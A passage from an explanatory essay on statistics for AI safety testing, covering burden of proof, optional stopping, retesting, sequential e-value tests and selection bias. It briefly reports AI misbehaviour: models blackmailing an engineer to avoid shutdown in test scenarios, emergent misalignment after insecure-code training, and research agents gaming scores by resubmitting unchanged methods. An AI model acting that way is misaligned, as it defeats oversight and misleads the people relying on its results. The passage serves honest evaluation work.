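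The reasoning is similar to Genin's proof that some drops are unavoidable. Suppose a consistent rule returns the verdict "this model can leak the password" for 20% of clean samples of 100 responses, but for under 1% of clean samples at some larger size. Now take a model that can leak, but so rarely that both samples are almost certain to be clean. The chance that the rule returns the correct verdict falls by about 19 percentage points when the sample grows.

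Answering "no leak" until a leak appears avoids this problem. If the model can leak, each extra response only raises the chance of detecting a leak.

The theorem is much less helpful for verdicts about a maximum failure rate, because the simpler answer depends on which side includes the limit itself. If the choice is between "at most 1%" and "more than 1%", the simpler answer is "at most 1%", so the evaluator has to prove danger. Moving a rate of exactly 1% to the other side makes "1% or more" the simpler answer, and the evaluator then has to prove safety. That difference is too small to decide the burden of proof. The 3% rule at the start called a model safe if it failed on fewer than 3% of requests, so its simpler answer was "unsafe".

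The claim that a model never fails can't be reversed in this way, but it can be false before anyone runs a test. Unless the developer blocks the least likely words, a model that picks its words at random gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, including texts that count as failures. It is more useful to ask whether the failure is frequent enough to matter, which again requires evaluators to set a maximum rate and choose where to put the burden of proof.

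### What a preference for simplicity doesn't justify

An evaluator could follow Ockham's razor, report "no leak", and still think that a leak is more likely than not. Many people, including the philosopher Richard Swinburne, take the razor to mean that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes Swinburne and objects that the maxim is too imprecise to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. The Ockham theorems are precise, but they don't support Swinburne's claim. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reject arguments that give simple theories a higher probability from the start, because those arguments assume what they set out to prove.

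The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick objects that such a rule gives no reason to trust what the current theory predicts. Genin replies that a conclusion needs no justification beyond the reliability of the method that produced it, and that predicting and choosing a theory are different tasks, which may need different methods. Neither reply will satisfy a developer deciding whether to release the model this week, because the developer needs to know how likely the next million responses are to include a leak.

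The preference also depends on how the evaluator divides the possibilities. The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds that are green until some date and blue afterwards. A model could likewise be harmless up to a certain input on the list and harmful from then on. Suppose an evaluator always predicts that the next input will be the first harmful one, but switches to "never harmful" after 100 harmless responses. If the possible answers are "never" and each starting point, the evaluator never abandons a true answer for a false one. If harm begins at input 200, for example, every starting point it predicted before switching was false. But if the only possible answers are "never" and "at some point", the same evaluator in the same case starts with the true answer and abandons it after 100 responses.

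If the goal is to minimise all changes of verdict, not just regressive ones, "never" is the better default under both divisions. But not everyone needs to minimise changes. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) describes people with different "switching tolerances", the number of times each is willing to change their mind. A safety agency willing to change its verdict twice could start with "some input leaks the password" and stay within its limit.

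The default verdict also depends on background assumptions. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues that what counts as simple depends on a person's perspective and prior beliefs, so no version of the razor can justify induction in general. Simplicity ranks answer part of this objection because rewording the hypotheses doesn't change their ranks, but the ranks still depend on which possibilities the evaluator takes seriously. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) similarly notes that its theorem guarantees correct predictions in the long run only if the truth is among the possibilities chosen at the start. If a developer admits planting a leak somewhere on the list, "none" is no longer a possible answer, so a clean result can't make it the default.

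The razor also allows an evaluator to give no verdict. In Genin's definition, suspending judgement is always among the simplest responses, so an evaluator who reports "no leak found in 5,000 inputs, no conclusion yet" doesn't violate the razor. Sometimes suspending judgement is the only way to avoid an unnecessary change of verdict. If the first leak comes from an input that is both very long and written in French, length and language explain it equally well, and an evaluator who picks one may have to retract it after the next leak. But waiting delays the answer, possibly forever.

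### Caution without a verdict of danger

A precautionary policy treats a model as dangerous until someone shows that it is safe. A regulator can keep a model off the market without claiming to know that it is dangerous, just as people wear seat belts on journeys they expect to finish safely. This differs from the contrary ornithologist, who insists that a nonblack raven exists after seeing only black ones. Because the razor restricts conclusions rather than actions, it conflicts with precaution only if the evaluator has to announce "this model leaks" to stop the release.

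How strong the evidence has to be depends on what each mistake costs. Kaur calculates this with a standard rule from decision theory. Let L be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \times L \le P(\text{safe})$$

so the odds that the model is unsafe must be at most 1/L after the test. The odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the result for an unsafe model divided by its probability for a safe one. Dividing by the prior odds gives the highest likelihood ratio that still justifies release:

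$$\tau = \frac{1}{L \times \text{prior odds}}$$

If a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, τ is 0.01. To justify a pass, a clean result must then be at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Kaur's calculation compares an unsafe model that fails at rate p with a safe model that fails half as often. Reaching the 100-fold ratio takes 915 clean trials when p is 1%, 9,204 when p is 0.1% and 92,097 when p is 0.01%.

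The same formula shows how much each assumption matters:

| Cost ratio L | Prior odds, unsafe to safe | τ | Clean trials, p = 1% | Clean trials, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 |
| 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 0.0001 | 1,829 | 18,407 |
| 100 | 1 to 10 | 0.1 | 458 | 4,602 |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Making a false pass 100 times worse only doubles the number of trials needed, because each clean trial multiplies the evidence that the system is safe. About half as many trials are needed if "safe" means practically never failing, rather than failing half as often as an unsafe system.

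The last row is troubling because a developer who puts the odds of danger at one to 100 can satisfy the formula without running any tests, even though a false pass would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator who starts from even odds would require 915 clean trials for the same model. They agree on how bad each error is and on what any test result would mean, and differ only in their prior odds. The Ockham theorems can't settle this disagreement because they don't use prior probabilities. In practice, the burden of proof depends heavily on whose prior odds go into the formula, so an evaluator who uses a threshold should publish those odds and how much worse they consider a false pass than a false alarm.

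The formula also covers only two options, release and delay. A developer who can't run 92,097 trials could instead release the model to a small group or remove its access to the password. Either step would reduce the harm from a false pass, and therefore the number of trials required. Meanwhile, the evaluator can keep reporting that it has found no leak.

### Adding a second failure rate

For many verdicts, choosing between a simple and a complex hypothesis means choosing how many numbers to estimate. Suppose an evaluator collects 500 responses in English and 500 in Swahili. The simple hypothesis is that the model has the same failure rate in both languages, and the complex one allows a different rate for each. The complex hypothesis always fits the data at least as well, because it can set the two rates equal, so the evaluator needs to decide how much better the fit must be to justify a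 second rate.

Statisticians often use one of two scores for this, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For k estimated rates and n responses in total,

$$AIC = 2k - 2\ln(\text{likelihood}), \qquad BIC = k\ln n - 2\ln(\text{likelihood})$$

where the likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting rates. The lower score wins. Let D be twice the amount by which the second rate raises the logarithm of the likelihood. AIC adds the second rate if D is above 2, and BIC adds it if D is above ln n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 responses and 13.8 for a million.

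If the languages really share one rate, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whatever the sample size. D then exceeds 2 in about 16% of tests, and in those tests AIC adds a needless second rate. For BIC, the chance of this error is about 0.9% with 1,000 responses and falls toward zero as the evaluator collects more, so BIC is consistent here, unlike AIC.

BIC achieves this by missing more small, real differences. The table shows large-sample approximations of how often each method misses a difference of two standard errors. The second column gives the size of that difference when failure rates are around 2%.

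| Responses in total | Two standard errors | Needless second rate, AIC | Needless second rate, BIC | Missed difference, AIC | Missed difference, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 16% | 0.9% | 28% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.56 points | 16% | 0.2% | 28% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 points | 16% | 0.02% | 28% | 96% |

Given enough responses, BIC will detect any fixed difference, and with a million responses the differences it misses are mostly too small to matter. With 1,000 responses, it often misses important differences. If the model fails on 2% of English requests and 4% of Swahili ones, AIC detects the difference about two thirds of the time and BIC less than a quarter of the time. BIC needs roughly 3,000 responses to do as well as AIC does with 1,000. When BIC misses the difference, the evaluator reports a single failure rate of about 3%, even though the model fails Swahili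 speakers twice as often as English speakers.

Supporters of AIC usually defend it as a tool for prediction. Genin doubts this defence because nobody has shown, without assuming prior probabilities, that AIC always predicts better than naive alternatives. In this example, always using one rate predicts better if the languages are the same, and always using two predicts better if they are very different.

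Estimating a separate rate for each language does limited harm here if the two rates are the same. Each estimate uses half the data, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. If the safety standard has to hold for speakers of each language, missing a real difference is usually worse, so the evaluator should report a separate interval for each language even when the single-rate model has the better BIC.

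## Deciding when to stop collecting samples

All these calculations assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials before seeing any results. But evaluators often look at early results and then decide whether to send more prompts, which statisticians call optional stopping. Each extra response is as informative as the earlier ones, but the calculated error rates no longer hold.

### Looking at results along the way

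Suppose the evaluator wants to pass only models that fail on fewer than 1% of requests, and tests a model that fails on exactly 1%. The fixed designs from earlier allow no failures in 299 prompts, one in 473 or two in 628, and each has a 5% chance of passing this model. But if the evaluator starts with 299 prompts and extends the test to 473 and then 628 whenever there are too many failures to pass, the chance of passing it rises to 9.3%.

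The chance of a false pass rises because the evaluator adds prompts only after a disappointing result, so the extra prompts can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. Stopping early because of bad results doesn't cause this problem. If a pass requires zero failures, the evaluator can stop at the first failure without making a false pass more likely.

Medical statisticians worked out the size of the effect decades ago, because doctors want to end a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that testing at the 5% level after each of five equally spaced batches of data gives a false positive 14.2% of the time, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives similar figures and the stricter level that each test needs to keep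 the overall risk at 5%:

| Number of looks | False positives, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The risk of a false positive is 53% with 1,000 looks, and a false positive is certain with unlimited looks. Pocock also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had looked at interim results. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

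Checking one growing sample ten times gives at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten tests on separate samples. The rate is lower because each check includes the data from the earlier ones.

### Patching and retesting

AI developers often do run separate tests. A model fails, they change it, and they test it again with new prompts. If the patches change nothing, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 4.95% chance of passing each clean-299 test, so its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is

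$$1-(1-0.0495)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Anyone who sees only the tenth report will think that the model passed a test with a 5% risk of error.

Some patches do work. Suppose every model starts with a 1% failure rate, each patch has a one in ten chance of permanently lowering it to 0.1%, and the developer retests until the model passes. About 34% of the models released this way would still fail on 1% of requests. If half the patches worked, the share would be 9%. The reliability of the final pass therefore depends partly on how often the developer's patches work, which the test doesn't measure.

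An evaluator can allow for retests by dividing the 5% chance of a false pass among the planned attempts. With ten attempts, each can have a 0.5% chance, which requires 528 clean responses per attempt instead of 299. This only works if the developer reports every attempt.

Automated researchers can run many more attempts than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception in small language models. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model with it and received a score. A check of 1,601 agent runs found cheating in 2.4% of them, and one of the main kinds was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

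Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best result is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. This bias occurs even when the agents are honest. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value.

### Reusing the same prompts

The developer at least used new prompts for each of its ten attempts. Reusing the old ones can make a retest worthless. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others. A test of 299 prompts will find about three failures. If the developer blocks those exact prompts and repeats the test, the model will show no failures, even though it still fails on almost exactly 1% of new requests.

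*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains the problem in terms of information. Machine-learning researchers keep some data, called a holdout set, out of training to test the finished model. The test is valid because the model doesn't depend on the holdout set. When researchers change the model in response to a result, the next version depends on the holdout set through the information in that result.

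An algorithm called Thresholdout limits what researchers learn from the holdout set. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it reports the holdout average with random noise added. Researchers can then reuse the holdout set for a very large number of checks, as long as only a limited number of them reveal overfitting, which is when a model's good score on the training data doesn't carry over to new data.

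A simpler version of the argument is to count possible histories. If everything the developer has learned from the test set fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and the risk of error on the next test grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Ten pass/fail answers could produce 1,024 histories, but a developer who stops at the first pass has seen only fails before each attempt. There is then only one possible history each time, so the error risks of the ten attempts add up. The same 528 secret prompts could serve for all ten attempts and keep the total risk at 5%, as long as the developer learns nothing except "fail". The guarantee no longer holds if the developer learns which prompts failed.

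Similar prompts can also spoil a test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on good responses to very similar scenarios reduced its misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%, and adding the model's ethical reasoning to those responses reduced it to 3%. Anthropic then got the same improvement from very different training data, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, whereas training on prompts close to the test had not improved results on the company's held-out assessment.

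A good score on the original scenarios therefore doesn't show which kind of improvement a model has made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar gap. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it gave almost no harmful answers in the standard test. With an instruction that resembled the original coding data, the rate was ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

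Chen and colleagues used separate tests to improve, select and evaluate methods. The agents tried to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks for each problem without seeing the test questions. The researchers then used another, hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the winner in simulated conversations. This last test gives the most trustworthy estimate of the improvement, because the winner wasn't chosen for its results there, which might have been lucky.

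### Planning a few early looks

Evaluators who want to look at early results can use a group-sequential design, which fixes in advance when they will look and how strong the evidence must be each time. In one such design for the 1% standard, a model passes if its first 368 responses are all clean. If there are any failures, the test continues to 497 responses, and the model passes if it has failed only once. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes 5.0% of the time. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time, the same as with a fixed sample of 473, and in 69% of tests it passes after only 368 responses.

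Pocock's design for clinical trials requires the same level of significance at each analysis of the data. He illustrates it with a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations at five points. At the last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 4%, which would have been significant in a single test, but the design required a p-value below 1.58%. Pocock describes the advantage as interesting but inconclusive.

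O'Brien and Fleming's alternative is very strict at first and close to the usual 5% at the end. For example, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, a trial in intensive care, planned three analyses at significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. This gave two chances to stop early and required 560 patients, only 14 more than the 546 needed for a single analysis.

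*Unconditional Exact Tests for Binomial Proportions in the Group Sequential Setting* (Hakhu, 2014) describes a leukaemia trial from the 1980s that used such a rule. At the first formal analysis, with 45 patients in each group, 78% of those on the new drug and 56% of those on the old one were in complete remission. The difference was 2.24 standard errors, enough for an ordinary 5% test but below the limit of 2.86 for that stage. With 65 patients in each group, the difference was 2.45 standard errors, above the new limit of 2.38, and the monitoring board recommended ending the trial. The researchers had added the stopping rule after the trial began, which is riskier than planning it from the start because interim results could influence the choice of limits.

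### Monitoring after every response

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets an evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses with each result and stops testing when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. Wald published the test in the 1940s, and wartime factories used it for quality control.

Suppose the hypotheses in the safety test are failure rates of 0.1% and 1%. A harmless response has a probability of 0.999 under the first and 0.99 under the second, so each one multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The ratio starts at 1, and the evaluator may declare the model safe when the ratio reaches 20.

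The limit of 20 works because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times \frac{0.001}{0.01} = 1$$

A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't borrow will have at most $1 on average, whatever rule they use for quitting. Their chance of reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, because with a higher chance they could average more than $1 by quitting at $20. The evaluator's risk of a false pass is likewise at most 5%, even if they check the results after every response and set no limit on the number of prompts. If the model fails more than 1% of the time, the gambler loses money on average and a false pass is even less likely.

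An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis, and rejecting the hypothesis only when the e-value reaches 1/α keeps the risk of a wrong rejection at or below α. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the running likelihood ratio gives the same test as Wald's without the lower limit at which the evaluator accepts the hypothesis.

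The freedom to stop at any time costs some extra prompts:

| Failures so far | Trials needed, fixed design | Trials needed, e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

The evaluator has to choose one row before testing with a fixed design, but can use all the rows during the same test with the e-value. A model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 72% chance of passing after 332 responses and a 90% chance of passing by 587. If the evaluator gives up at 587, the test uses about 404 responses on average.

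Choosing 0.1% as the alternative affects which safe models pass, but not the limit on false passes. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises only if the true failure rate is below about 0.39%. A model with a rate of 0.5% also meets the 1% standard, but it has only a 51% chance of passing, even with unlimited prompts. An evaluator who expects such models should choose an alternative closer to 1%, such as 0.5%, although even the best models will then need more prompts to pass.

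Wald's lower limit lets the evaluator stop when the evidence goes against the model. If the limit is 1/20, a second failure at or before trial 179 ends the test with a verdict against the model. If the trials are independent, the test is certain to end eventually, even when the true failure rate lies between the two hypotheses. At a rate of 0.39%, where the evidence tends to move neither way, the test here still takes fewer than 800 trials on average. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the problem, at least for independent trials, when it suggests that medical researchers seldom adopted Wald's test because it continues forever in such cases.

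### Sequential tests of language models

Several recent papers apply these methods to language models. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models can read price charts, notes that evaluations through paid services often end early because money runs out or the provider withdraws the model. An e-value remains valid under any stopping rule, including running out of money, whereas an ordinary test is invalid if the results influence when it ends. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same idea to estimation. It chooses the most informative samples, evaluates them one at a time and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. The intervals are designed to stay valid however often the evaluator checks them.

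*E-valuator* (2025) uses e-values to monitor an AI agent while it works. A second model scores the agent after each step, and E-valuator computes a ratio that divides the probability of the scores so far in unsuccessful runs by their probability in successful runs. According to a summary in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α limits the chance of a false alarm during a successful run to α, however many steps the run takes. For example, a threshold of 20 triggers an alarm in at most 5% of successful runs. In practice, the two distributions of scores must be estimated from earlier runs.

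Evaluators may also use earlier failures to choose which prompts to send next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that e-values remain valid in this case if the evaluator tests the claim that the model reaches a minimum accuracy in every group of inputs above a certain size. If the claim is true, no strategy for choosing groups can increase the e-value on average. This kind of search can't estimate the model's average accuracy, because it deliberately picks hard cases.

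The method was applied to a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, such as housing and substance use. When the required accuracy was 83%, an automated auditor learned to pick cases from the weak categories, even though these had not been identified in advance. In a separate simulation where the weak group was identified from the start, an auditor needed only 15 to 25 cases to expose it.

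Passing such an audit means less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues define a pass as evidence against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a weak group within a set number of cases. They prove that until the auditor has examined that many cases, no test with a valid error limit can detect a deserved pass more often than it would declare a false one. An evaluator can therefore announce a weakness early but has to examine the full number of cases before announcing a pass. In their experiments, models with real weaknesses often passed when the auditor used an inflexible strategy. Those passes were mathematically correct because the strategy would not have found the weakness, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the model was reliable.

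The UK AI Security Institute's optstop software aims instead to save money by stopping once an estimate is precise enough. Pilditch (2026) explains in *Knowing When to Stop* that the software calculates a Bayesian interval for the model's score and normally stops when the interval is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trial runs with about 2,000 planned responses each, this rule would have cut the number of responses by 57% to 97%. Scores from the full and shortened runs differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

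That is accurate enough for many capability tests, but not for rare failures. In a simplified version with a uniform prior, the interval would be narrower than five points after 68 harmless responses, even though failure rates of almost 5% would still be plausible. Pilditch therefore treats the interval as five times wider when the score is below 1%. The simplified version would then continue to 348 responses, close to the number required by the 1% standard. None of the nine main runs had a score low enough to trigger this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

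The safeguard also applies only at the low end of the scale. It works if the evaluator scores harmful responses as 1 and harmless ones as 0, but not if the evaluator scores refusals as 1, because a safe model would then score near 100%. A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one set of simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

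### Whether the reason for stopping matters

Pilditch justifies the Bayesian approach partly by the stopping rule principle, under which the reason for ending a test doesn't change what the data show. Suppose two evaluators each collect 473 responses, and only the last is a failure. One planned to collect exactly 473, and the other planned to stop at the first failure. Although their data are identical, they get different p-values when testing against a true failure rate of 1%. The first evaluator's p-value is 5.0%, the chance of seeing at most one failure in 473 responses. The second's is 0.9%, the chance of seeing no failures in the first 472.

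A Bayesian analysis gives the same answer under both plans. The probability of the data under one plan is a fixed multiple of its probability under the other, whatever the failure rate, so the multiple cancels when the evaluator compares rates. On this view, it would be strange for a model's safety to depend on what an evaluator intended to do if the results had been different.

Frequentists reply that an error rate describes a procedure, not a single set of data. *Sequential Medical Trials* (Anscombe, 1963) describes how Armitage made controlling both kinds of error a primary requirement for trials. Regulators have a similar reason to care about stopping rules, because developers who can keep testing until they pass will get more unsafe models approved.

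Bayesian stopping rules and fixed designs offer different guarantees. Suppose a Bayesian tester starts with a uniform prior on a model's failure rate and passes the model as soon as there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. The model then passes after 298 responses with no failures, 472 with one or 627 with two, which are almost the same numbers as in the fixed designs. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has a 9% chance of passing by the 627th response, and with unlimited prompts it is certain to pass eventually.

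The Bayesian guarantee still holds, because it is an average over all the models that the prior describes. If their failure rates follow the prior, at least 95% of the models that pass are safe, however the evaluator decides when to stop. The e-value limits the risk of a false pass for each failure rate of 1% or more, including those close to 1%. The e-value's guarantee seems more useful to a regulator who doesn't trust anyone's prior, or who expects developers to submit models that barely miss the standard.

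The gap is smaller when there are only two possible rates. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) separates measuring evidence from checking whether the measurement stays valid under optional stopping, and from making the decision that follows. Both camps can use the likelihood ratio as the measure. If the rate is either 0.1% or 1%, and both are equally likely at first, a ratio of 20 in favor of 0.1% means a 95% probability that the model has the lower rate.

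Neither approach justifies hiding earlier tests. If nine patches have barely changed a model and the developer reports only the tenth test, a Bayesian would still want the first nine results, because they are evidence about almost the same model.

### When a tiny difference becomes significant

Fixing the sample size in advance avoids optional stopping, but a very large fixed sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose the old version of a model is known to fail on 1% of requests, and the new version fails on 10,200 of a million test requests. The change is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044), but it amounts to only two extra failures per 10,000 requests. Spanos (2023) explains in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem* that if the significance level stays the same while the sample grows, the test's power keeps increasing, so it eventually detects differences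 too small to matter.

The result may not even be evidence of a change. One hypothesis is that the failure rate is still exactly 1%. Another is that it has changed and could be anything from 0% to 2%, with every value equally plausible. The 10,200 failures are about 11 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. With 120 failures in 10,000 requests, the p-value is the same, but that count is about equally probable under both hypotheses. This conflict between a significance test and a Bayesian comparison is called Lindley's paradox, after the statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957.

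The paradox arises because the second hypothesis spreads its probability over many rates, and in a large sample nearly all of them fit the observed 1.02% poorly. The significance test doesn't measure how well the second hypothesis predicts the data. But the Bayesian result depends heavily on the range of rates. If the second hypothesis covers only rates from 0.9% to 1.1%, the two hypotheses explain the million responses about equally well, so the paradox doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

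Spanos's remedy is to follow a significance test with a "severity evaluation" to determine how large a difference the data support. To assess the claim that the new model's failure rate is above some value, the evaluator calculates the probability that a model with that rate would have failed fewer times than the new model did. For a rate of 1.0036%, this probability is about 95%, so the data strongly support the claim that the new rate is higher than that. For 1.1%, it is practically zero. The new version is probably slightly worse, but the data give no support to the claim that it is worse by a tenth of a percentage point. Spanos stresses that this reasoning requires the statistical model's assumptions to be approximately true.

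The evaluator can avoid the confusion by setting an equivalence margin before the test, which is the smallest difference that would matter. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the new version counts as practically unchanged if the whole confidence interval for its failure rate lies between 0.9% and 1.1%. The million responses give an interval from 1.00% to 1.04%, so the verdict is "practically unchanged" even though the difference is statistically significant.

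A margin also stops an evaluator from treating a small, inconclusive test as proof that nothing has changed. If the new version fails 100 times in 10,000 requests, the observed rate is 1% and there is no significant difference. But the interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, which is too wide to show equivalence. An evaluator needs about 104,000 requests for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the rate really is 1%. Here more samples make the verdict more reliable, because the margin doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

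The margin has to suit the decision. Pilditch used two percentage points to check whether stopping early changed the scores. The average change across the nine runs was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.3, well within that margin. For a test of rare failures, the same margin would treat failure rates of 1% and 3% as equivalent. When Pilditch looked at the runs separately, three were inconclusive with the two-point margin, but two of those three passed with a wider one. Choosing the margin after seeing such results could therefore let an evaluator decide the verdict.

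Deciding what size of difference matters can also show when more data would be pointless. *Decision aid and cost compensation influence uptake of PSA-based early detection* reports a trial of ways to help men decide about prostate cancer screening. After 927 participants, the researchers found no clinically relevant effect on how conflicted the men felt about the decision. They calculated that with 3,272 participants, a difference of less than one point on their scale might become statistically significant, but it would be too small to matter to patients, so the steering committee stopped the trial.

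## Checking for errors that every sample shares

Sample-size calculations and stopping rules deal with random error but not with bias, which can come from unrepresentative prompts or a grader that keeps making the same mistake. As the evaluator adds samples, the confidence interval shrinks but stays centred on the wrong number.

### Large surveys that missed the truth

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States show how large such errors can be. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys' estimates of how many adults had received a first dose with the official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

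| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The CDC's records are imperfect, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still have been at least 14 points too high. In April 2021, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

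Axios–Ipsos recruited people by post and gave tablets and internet access to those who weren't online at home. The Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users and didn't adjust for education, although people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But adjusting for known differences isn't always enough. Household Pulse adjusted for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high.

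A biased test can also mismeasure changes, because the bias cancels out only if it stays constant. Here, the errors were only a few points in January and grew as the vaccination campaign went on.

### How selection produces the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this kind of error. (Meng also worked on the vaccination study.) Take a population of N conversations with an AI model, of which an evaluator examines n. For each conversation, let G be 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't, and let R be 1 if the conversation is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The average of R over the population is the sampled share, f = n/N. The failure rate in the sample is the population average of RG divided by f, so its error is

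$$\bar G_{sample}-\bar G_{population} = \frac{\overline{RG}-f\,\bar G_{population}}{f} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)). Substituting this gives Meng's identity:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and being a failure, and σ is the standard deviation of G. The middle factor depends only on the share of the population in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, with a typical size of about 1/√N, but ρ can be larger when people choose whether to take part.

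Even a tiny correlation makes a large sample much less accurate. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, is only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The same arithmetic applies to conversations with an AI model. Suppose a model fails in 2% of 100 million conversations, and the developer examines one million that users have agreed to share. If ρ is −0.005, the identity gives an error of −0.7 points, so the measured rate is 1.3%. Here, even this small correlation means that failed conversations are about a third less likely than others to be in the sample. People who misuse a model could easily be that much less willing to share what they typed.

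If users keep sharing in this pattern, typical samples of different sizes give these results:

| Shared conversations | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.6% to 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 1.1% to 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 1.28% to 1.33% |

Only the smallest sample's interval includes the true rate of 2%. As long as failed conversations are a third less likely to be shared, a larger sample doesn't reduce the error, because ρ grows by just enough to cancel the fall in the identity's middle factor.

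### A larger trial with weaker evidence

A larger follow-up study can have worse selection bias than the study before it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports this problem in its own experiments on whether AI tools speed up experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

In an early 2025 experiment, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The experiment had 246 tasks, according to domenic.me, a participant's website. The follow-up, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new ones, but both intervals included zero.

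By then, some developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Random assignment can't correct for these missing developers and tasks, because it happens after developers have chosen which tasks to submit.

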